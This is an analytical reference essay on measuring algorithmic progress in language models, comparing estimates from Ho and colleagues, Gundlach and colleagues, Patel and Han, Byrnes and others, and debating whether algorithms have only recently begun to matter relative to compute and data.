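When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. When the new exponent is larger, the saving grows with compute. If α/β = 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 100,000^0.2 = 10. The same method that saved half the compute in a small experiment would then save 95% in a run with 100,000 times as much compute.

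### The 44-fold and 22,000-fold estimates

The best-known early estimate concerns image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of image classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the most efficient, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. It made 22 times fewer passes over the images and used half as much compute per pass. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

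Hernandez and Brown's figure depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. After 62 passes through its training data, AlexNet was within half a percent of the accuracy it reached after 90. If its developers had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold gain. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that this kind of estimate can vary about tenfold with the target. An old network can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, but might never reach a hard one. Hernandez and Brown thought their own figure was probably too low, because it leaves out how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match AlexNet.

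Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image classifiers. They credited roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on two standard collections of text. They started from the usual scaling law for N parameters and D training tokens, then treated a later publication date as if it made both numbers larger:

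N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are fitted rates. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate n + d even if physical compute stays constant. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

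At that rate, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, though later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where compute accounts for about 58% of the growth.

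Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in predictions between pairs of models. They used Shapley values, which credit each input with its average effect over every order in which the inputs could have improved:

| From | To | Larger model | More training text | Better efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
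| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |

Across all their comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 5–40% of progress to algorithms and 60–95% to larger models and datasets together. They suspect that the share from algorithms fell mainly because spending on compute rose so fast.

The weakness of this method is that it counts as algorithmic progress everything that model size and the amount of text don't explain. The fit includes a date but no list of innovations, so if developers filter their text better or score their models more favourably, that also counts as an improvement in algorithms. Ho and colleagues accept that they can't separate better data from better use of data. They also found no pair of models in their dataset that directly showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

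The fit also treats all companies as equally skilled at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the effects of the two can be mixed up. Anson Ho revisited his own estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI. He reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower, and calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

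### Building the total from individual changes

Gundlach and colleagues instead tried to find the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. Their paper first appeared in November 2025, and they have since revised its figures.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a network and measure the effect. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

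| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's computation | Normalisation after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary positional encoding | Fixed wave-like encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05× |

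Multiplying the individual gains, along with the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 7.9-fold when they compared the modern transformer directly with the LSTM. The mismatch was similar for four changes made to transformers after 2017, which together gave a 1.33-fold gain instead of the predicted 3.55-fold.

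Their explanation is that components are designed to work together. An old part may do worse in a modern network than in its original one, so removing modern parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed. For the same reason, multiplying the gains reported in published papers will probably overstate total progress.

Some changes were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from the literature: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenisation. With these included, the total for small models is about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure is about 290 times larger.

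### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see whether the gap between them widened with scale. The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern transformers. The ratio of these exponents is 0.72, so by the formula above the transformer's gain should grow as about C^0.28.

Their measurements fit this. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. Lowering the loss to 2.5 takes an LSTM about 100 times as much compute, which should multiply that ratio by 100^0.28, or about 3.6, and bring it to 28, close to the 29 they measured. By contrast, a transformer without the post-2017 changes had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those changes saved almost the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

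The other change whose benefit grows with scale is a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that, for the same increase in compute, both should grow roughly 3.2 times. The two rules agree fairly well for small models but diverge as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and their formula gives about 7-fold at 10²³.

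They chose 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs because the trend for notable models had reached about that level by 2023. Their full reconstruction at this scale is:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the post-2017 changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. The total gain works out to 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. It is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could be due to better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations they missed, or error in their exponents.

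Whether algorithms seem to be improving exponentially depends on which old method one chooses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of recent mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A company that switched to transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would have pulled further ahead of the LSTM each year, and under Ho and colleagues' method, some of that lead would probably count as new algorithms.

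It also means that small developers have benefited much less. For a model trained on 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the team estimates a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would predict over ten years.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The main weakness of this work is that its experiments were small. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the 352-fold figure assumes that both curves stay straight over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute.

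A small error in the exponents would greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they also let the starting point shift. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

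The total is sensitive to revision, as the first version put the gain at 6,930-fold for the same period, about twice the present figure. The share from the two large changes has hardly moved. It was 91% at 2025 levels of compute in MIT FutureTech's summary of the first version.

The LSTM might also have done better with better settings, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that this could narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. But the test may have understated the transformer's advantage, because it used training sequences of only 128 tokens and transformers are probably better than LSTMs at using long contexts.

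Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the scaling exponent is mixed. Some studies of translation and other tasks found almost no effect, while one on speech found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. The transformer's advantage plausibly grows with scale, and small-scale experiments directly support this, but nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to confirm the 352-fold figure.

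### Better data or better models?

All of these studies of language models measure the loss on a fixed type of text, which is a poor way to detect improvements in training data. A developer who replaces random web pages with textbooks and worked mathematics may get a much more useful model that is no better at predicting the original web pages.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In an essay reproduced with a discussion in *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, he observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but perform far better. He credits their training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. He compares the older models to a child who takes an exam unprepared, and the newer ones to a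 child whose parents have drilled it for years on similar questions.

Millidge also cites the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which was about $1 billion each and, as far as he can tell, came mostly from AI developers. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which he considers a real algorithmic advance, although it too depends on good data.

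The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is suggestive but not controlled. Training on a larger dataset takes more compute, which may account for part of the improvement. Companies' spending on data is evidence that they expect it to help, but it doesn't measure how much the data helps. Millidge suggested a better test, which is to train old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute each time.

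Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in their revised paper. Patel and Han chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. They trained combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, adjusting each model's size to suit its compute budget. Every model used the same tokeniser and context length.

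Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the models were compared on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a 12.0-fold gain and the change in recipe a 3.7-fold gain.

### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han also report that the gains from data and from models are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, then modelled each score as the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the dataset. This explained 88% of the variation in scores.

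If the savings in compute were independent too, they should multiply to about 12.0 × 3.7 = 44. But when Patel and Han measured the effect of changing both, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which over six years comes to

1.57⁶ ≈ 15.

Their error bars, from 1.49 to 1.65, give a range of about 11 to 20, so the random error they estimated doesn't explain the shortfall.

Both results can be correct, because one concerns benchmark scores and the other concerns compute. A sum of separate effects can fit the 49 scores well overall and still overestimate one of them, the score for the newest recipe on the newest data. Each score also came from a single training run.

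Scale may explain part of the difference. With the 2025 data alone, a model needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match the 2019 baseline at 10¹⁹. At that smaller scale, the 2025 recipe may save less compute than it does at 10¹⁹. Very small models also score close to guessing on many benchmarks, which makes further improvements hard to measure.

So the reported independence does not hold for savings in compute. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, someone who already had the 2025 data would gain only another 15/12, or 1.25-fold, from the newer recipe, while adding the data to the newer recipe would gain 15/3.7, or about 4-fold. Averaged over the two orders, data accounts for about 72% of the combined gain on a log scale. Data clearly contributed more, but the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is not a fixed division of the credit. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among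 architectural changes, where the measured total was 36% of the predicted one, compared with 34% here.

Patel and Han list several reasons for caution. They chose only one recipe and one dataset to represent each year, and they tuned little except the learning rate, so the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars show. The benchmarks consist of ordinary English questions. The Pile, a dataset that includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because little of that material helps with such questions. A test of programming might have ranked the datasets differently.

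They also think that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They suspect that model research has been most valuable for making large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory. For example, a new way of normalising vectors may save little compute in a small model but prevent a large one from failing. Their experiment could hardly detect this benefit, because its biggest runs used about a millionth of the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining.

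Finally, the test covers only pretraining on public web text, whose supply is limited. It leaves out data written by paid experts, most synthetic data and all reinforcement learning.

### Byrnes's account

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) also concludes that improvements to the core learning method have been modest. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, separates these improvements from four other kinds of change: ways to handle long contexts, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and new abilities that don't translate easily into saved compute, such as reasoning at length.

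Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks better learning methods have cut the compute needed by less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He considers the work on long contexts very important but can't put a number on it. Hardware engineering can bring large savings at first, but these are limited because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time.

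As a check, he uses nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning methods | 5× |
| Hardware-specific engineering | 2.5× |
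| Total | 600× |

Because Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to the known total, they show only that his account is possible. But Patel and Han later measured quantities similar to two of the factors and found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes, the same ranking as in Byrnes's account.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one critic listed many innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including finer-grained experts and Muon, a newer optimiser that the critic says halves the compute needed by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these innovations came after 2023, when their study ends. The critic also pointed out that large training runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity from 2019 to 2025, which leaves little room for a large gain from hardware engineering. In response, Byrnes revised his essay and raised his guess for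 the gain from learning methods from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

That may still be too low for recent years. The updated OLMoE recipe needed only a fifth of the original's training tokens, and this advantage appeared at a far larger scale than any of the ablations here.

### Why the estimates disagree

Several other estimates are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then used families of Llama models, which share a training recipe, to estimate how much the score rises with compute alone, and credited the rest of the improvement to algorithms. If the score rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and by Δb a year for other reasons, the yearly saving is

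e^(Δb/k).

Their averages of k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297 give about 6-fold a year, but the result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 3.1 models seemed to benefit less from compute than earlier models, with k = 0.12, and using them alone gives about 20-fold. Across model families, the estimates ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. Its 60-fold figure averages the yearly rates across these levels, weighted by the author's judgement. Such trends rest on few models and can be extremely noisy. In an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

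Estimates of algorithmic progress also count gains from copying larger models, because most records of a small model's training compute leave out the compute used for the larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, used 3% of the training compute of the model it copied and kept 97% of that model's performance.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running a model instead of training it. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and allowing for competition and cheaper hardware leaves about 3-fold a year for algorithms. This nearly equals Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but Byrnes argues the match is a coincidence, because he thinks small models became cheaper to use mainly by learning from ever better large ones.

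The table puts the yearly estimates side by side.

| Source | What it measures | What it counts | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models | Model recipe only | 1.24× |
| Byrnes | His own judgement | Learning methods since the transformer, without the Chinchilla correction | About 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models | Recipe and data together | 1.57× |
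| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated from small models | Known changes since the LSTM | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss | Everything except model size and amount of text | About 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a model | Everything except hardware and competition | About 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks | Everything except training compute | About 6× |
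| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | His own judgement | All improvements in training, including data | About 10× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach each level | Everything, including copying | About 60× |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques in "algorithmic progress", while this reference counts data separately. The estimates at the bottom of the table include more kinds of improvement than those at the top and cover newer models, many of which learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

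The estimated contribution of data also depends on whether progress is measured by loss or by benchmarks. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, readers disagreed over whether Gundlach and colleagues' results were consistent with better data having had a large effect. A co-author replied that the study measures only loss, so the remaining gap of a few fold is weak evidence of how much data has improved performance on real tasks. The study's small estimate for data is therefore compatible with Patel and Han's large one.

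Researchers disagree about whether methods have improved steadily. Byrnes thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the one-off switch to transformers, whose advantage kept growing as models did. But Ho and colleagues' dataset includes 103 transformers of different sizes and dates, so their fit should in principle show whether later transformers were better than earlier ones of the same size. In practice, newer models also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their statistical model in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well as their preferred version. Their data therefore aren't enough to tell whether there was a steady stream of improvements or a few whose benefits grew with scale.

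Anson Ho now accepts that better data and a few scale-dependent changes explain much of what his earlier estimate measured. He is reluctant to credit everything to scale, because models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute. But he also finds his best guess, that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, hard to reconcile with the models' designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet their architectures look rather similar.

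High estimates can also come from counting the same improvement twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the compute needed about 4-fold a year. Byrnes imagines a company that buys so many chips that the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better software, even though outsiders have already counted the chips' full capacity as compute.

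The most defensible view is that compute contributed the largest share of progress in pretraining up to 2023, and that the transformer was by far the most important algorithm, largely because it made better use of that compute. Since 2019, better data has probably helped more than changes to the transformer, at least for small models on simple tests. There is no unique way to divide the credit between compute and the transformer, because LSTMs would have wasted much of the extra compute, and the transformer would have saved relatively little compute at the scale of 2012. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this as weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress, because the past rate may have depended on compute continuing to grow.

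## Have algorithms only recently begun to matter?

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer saved more compute than any other change of method, and it is now nine years old. Yet people who call for more research on algorithms often say that it has only recently become worthwhile. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. For years, simple methods improved reliably as developers gave them more compute and data.
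2. A better algorithm was therefore worth less than more compute.
3. Data and affordable compute are now running short.
4. The return on new algorithms has therefore risen.

The usual source for the first half of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make good use of compute had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. For example, chess programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs designed around expert understanding of the game. He thought researchers kept making the mistake of building in human knowledge because they planned for the compute they had, although much more would soon be available.

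After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, Gwern made the stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that simple neural units and learning algorithms will produce intelligence once they have enough compute and varied experience. On this view, abilities that seemed to need complicated designs, such as learning a new task from a few examples, would appear as networks grew.

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. In the age of scaling, he said, companies could be almost sure of better results if they added compute and data. But data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, so he saw the field going back to research, "just with big computers". The AI researcher Sara Hooker has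 made a similar case. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her as saying that less reliable gains from compute make computer scientists' work "interesting again".

### Did simple methods improve reliably with scale?

GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and its loss fell about as much as earlier scaling laws had predicted. Gwern had thought the gains might fade at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and showed no sign of this. It could also pick up tasks from examples in its prompt, though scores on the standard language tests had given little reason to expect this.

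Gwern's explanation is that a large network contains many partial solutions, some of which memorise answers while others calculate them. Memorising is easier at first, but a table of answers grows with the number of problems, and there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit ones. A procedure for addition stays the same size, so with enough varied examples it becomes the simplest way to fit the data. Gwern gives a similar example from video games, where agents trained on hundreds of levels did worse on new levels, while agents trained on thousands began to generalise.

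This is a plausible account of why scale helps generalisation, but Gwern offers it as a suggestion, and large models don't always generalise. GPT-3 still failed on larger multiplication problems after Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned it.

The reliability of scaling also depended on which method developers scaled. LSTMs improved more slowly with compute than transformers did, so progress in the age of scaling was smooth partly because of an algorithm from the age of research. Gwern thought the transformer design could still be improved, and called GPT-3's architecture obsolete even in 2020.

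### Was a better algorithm worth less than more compute?

The success of scaling doesn't imply that algorithms have only recently begun to matter. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method, so doubling either has the same effect. A better algorithm also saves more money as budgets grow. A method that halves the compute needed saves $500 on a $1,000 training run and $500 million on a $1 billion run.

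Sutskever told Patel that companies love the recipe of scaling up pretraining because it is a low-risk investment, while nobody can promise that researchers will come up with anything. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company can either double its compute or fund a project with a 5% chance of a hundredfold gain and a 95% chance of no gain. On average, the project multiplies efficiency by 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1, or about 6, but a sensible company could still choose compute because the project will probably fail. So companies' preference for scaling is weak evidence that algorithms had little value.

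Sutton's essay doesn't support the claim either, although people often cite it that way. It is about which algorithms to look for. Suppose a hand-built shortcut saves three-quarters of the compute in today's models but stops helping in larger ones. If the price of compute halves every two years, everyone can afford four times as much within four years, and the shortcut has lost its advantage. An algorithm whose benefit grows with compute does not have this problem. The transformer is a good example of what Sutton recommended, since it builds in little knowledge of language and trains efficiently on many chips.

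### Modern chips or modern papers in 2008?

In an online discussion soon after GPT-4 came out, people used a thought experiment to test the importance of algorithms. They asked whether sending modern AI chips back to 2008 would have sped up AI more than sending back the transformer paper and other research from the following decade.

The commenter who proposed it thought the papers would. With the chips alone, researchers would still have needed many years to reach something like GPT-3, because they spent most of their time deciding what to try, writing code and interpreting results. With the papers, they could have linked the graphics cards of the day, or had custom chips made, and trained a small GPT model within a year. The commenter suggested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, as a possible target.

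We can check roughly what 2008 hardware would have allowed. The fastest computer that year, Roadrunner, could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-J trained on about 400 billion tokens, so it took roughly

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs,

or five and a half months of Roadrunner's time at full speed. GPT-3 would have taken ten years, going by the compute figure that Gwern gives. Real training uses only part of a computer's capacity, and nobody would have lent researchers the world's fastest machine for a year on the strength of an unknown paper. So the papers would probably have produced much smaller models at first, at a scale where the transformer's advantage is also smaller.

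One commenter made the opposing argument, starting from AlexNet in 2012. Its main parts already existed, and its developers added scale by using graphics cards to train a deeper network than others had managed. Someone with modern chips could have done the same in 2008. The commenter challenged the other side to name anything important that had worked without large amounts of compute.

Yet this defender of compute also said he would probably rather have the transformer paper. The thought experiment can't show which input mattered more in general, because it compares a decade of research with an unspecified number of chips. But both versions strongly suggest that the chips would have been much less useful without the later algorithms, as would the papers without the later chips. That is strong evidence against the idea that algorithms have only recently begun to matter.

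### Are data and affordable compute running short?

A shortage of public text has not yet stopped progress, and developers can delay such a shortage in several ways. It is unclear how much the next increase in compute would achieve.

In Barkeshli and colleagues' fits to the Chinchilla data, a hundredfold increase in compute, with training text increased to match, removes between 52% and 56% of the reducible loss. That is consistent with Sutskever's claim that such an increase would make a difference but would not transform AI. But GPT-3 gives us reason to doubt his claim, because its ability to learn from examples in a prompt surprised most people even though its loss fell smoothly. The next hundredfold increase might bring a similar surprise, which we couldn't predict from a loss curve.

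Scaling can also become unaffordable before it stops working. Each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the last, but in these fits it removes the same fraction of a shrinking loss. If research costs stay about the same, looking for a better method must eventually become cheaper than buying the next tenfold increase. That part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when this will happen.

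### What reinforcement learning changed

The best evidence that the return on algorithms rose recently comes from reasoning models. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed the sources of the gains in October 2025 and estimated that the reinforcement learning had added only about 1% to the cost of training. In one comparison, it made the model somewhat better at answers of a fixed length and let it make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. The longer reasoning accounted for most of the improvement.

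So a change in training that took little compute greatly increased what developers could do with models and chips they already had. The models then needed more compute to answer, because an answer 30 times as long takes at least 30 times as much compute to write. But letting an older model write longer answers would not have had the same effect, since it had not learned to use the extra length.

Ord went on to argue that this new source of progress would soon become very expensive. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, he found that letting a model use 100 times as much compute per answer typically raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed that accuracy rose only half as fast with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A gain that takes a k-fold increase in compute per answer therefore takes roughly a

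k²-fold

increase in reinforcement learning. The last row of the table also relies on estimates by other researchers that 1,000 times as much compute per answer is worth about 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly the step from one early GPT model to the next.

| Improvement | Compute per answer | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3, its successor | 3× | 10× |
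| From 20% to 80% on AIME | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because they started with so little of it. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, and another raises it to 2. The next tenfold increase raises it to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point in late 2025, and that xAI had probably reached it with Grok 4. By his estimate, a further GPT-sized improvement from reinforcement learning alone would take five years of the world's electricity production.

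### How convincing is Ord's forecast?

The basic pattern is well supported, because the results for o3 continued the trend for o1. The millionfold figure is much less certain. OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis, so Ord had to infer its scale. The figure is also the square of a rough estimate, that one GPT generation is worth 1,000 times as much compute per answer. If the true value is 300, the required increase in reinforcement learning is about 90,000-fold, and if it is 3,000, the increase is about 9 million-fold.

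A second problem is that the pattern describes particular training methods, which researchers can change. Ord notes that reinforcement learning now gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as next-token prediction does.

Sutskever expects value functions to improve on this. A value function estimates whether an attempt is going well while it is still under way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. If it shows after 1,000 steps that an approach won't work, the model can learn from the mistake without finishing an attempt of 100,000 steps. Patel objected that DeepSeek's researchers had found it hard to judge half-finished reasoning, because a model may follow a wrong idea and then recover. Sutskever thought this was difficult but not impossible. He also said that a value function would only make learning faster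 and wouldn't allow anything new, so its benefit would be a compute-equivalent gain in the terms used here.

Long answers have also become cheaper. At the rate *The Price of Progress* found, falling prices offset a thirtyfold increase in cost in about two years, although they don't change Ord's estimate of the training cost.

Ord said in a later comment that he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027, not in 2026, partly because there was still room for more pretraining and better engineering. The large improvement in the models of 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast. If he is right about the cost of the next steps, the return on a more efficient training method has risen considerably, which was the conclusion of the original argument.

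### Were past algorithms unimportant, easy to find or dependent on scale?

If the claim that algorithms have only recently begun to matter means that they contributed little before, measurements of past progress rule it out for the transformer. They give more support to the view that later changes to the transformer were modest.

They could mean instead that good algorithms used to be easy to find and no longer are. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet's developers used two graphics cards, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. Those discoveries took little computing power to test, but that doesn't mean they were easy to find. LSTMs date from 1997, and researchers took another 20 years to arrive at the transformer. The number of researchers has grown enormously, and major advances don't seem to have become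 correspondingly more frequent. This is some reason to think that new ideas take more effort than they used to, though nobody has measured this well for AI.

The evidence best fits the view that algorithms show their full benefit only at scale. The transformer's measured advantage over LSTMs grew with compute. Patel observed, and Sutskever agreed, that people adopted the transformer gradually, as it succeeded at larger and larger scales. AlexNet mostly used old methods that had previously lacked enough compute. Reinforcement learning is even older, but it produced strong reasoning models only after pretraining had given them enough knowledge and skill to find some correct answers to learn from.

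The most important algorithms, however, gave some benefit at once and much more as compute grew, so it is too strong to say that they have only recently begun to matter. The transformer cut the compute needed several-fold even in small experiments, and heavy weight decay helps small models when data is scarce.

In the original argument, algorithms become valuable when compute stops helping. But if algorithms depend on scale, their value can rise while compute is still growing, because each new method can improve larger models and old ideas may begin to work at larger scale. Reasoning models seem to fit the second explanation better, since the companies that developed them were still spending heavily on compute.

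### Would a new paradigm take long to arrive?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that even if today's methods reach their limits, this would not delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) by much.

His first argument uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting at least another t years is

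T / (T + t).

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of going another three years without an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that one will arrive in that time. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives about a 25% chance within five years. He thinks this may be too cautious, because the number of researchers is growing and AI can increasingly help them.

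The calculation is a useful reply to anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but its result depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks includes long reasoning in 2024. If that counts, T is two years and the chance of the next advance within eight months is 25%. More seriously, the next big advance may not be the one that is missing. Researchers might invent something as useful as the transformer that still doesn't let a model learn a job as a person does.

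His second argument is that companies have little reason to pursue a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they would try the many proposals they already have, and progress would resume from the same point after a few months. He says the five-year delay between the transformer and ChatGPT would not recur, because most of that time went into building up scale that now exists.

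Alexander's view is almost the opposite of Sutskever's view that there are more companies than ideas. Both think the industry concentrated on scaling and neglected alternatives, but they disagree about whether a good alternative already exists. Reasoning models give Alexander some support, since developers found this new way to use compute while people were worrying about the limits of pretraining, though the next advance may not come as quickly.

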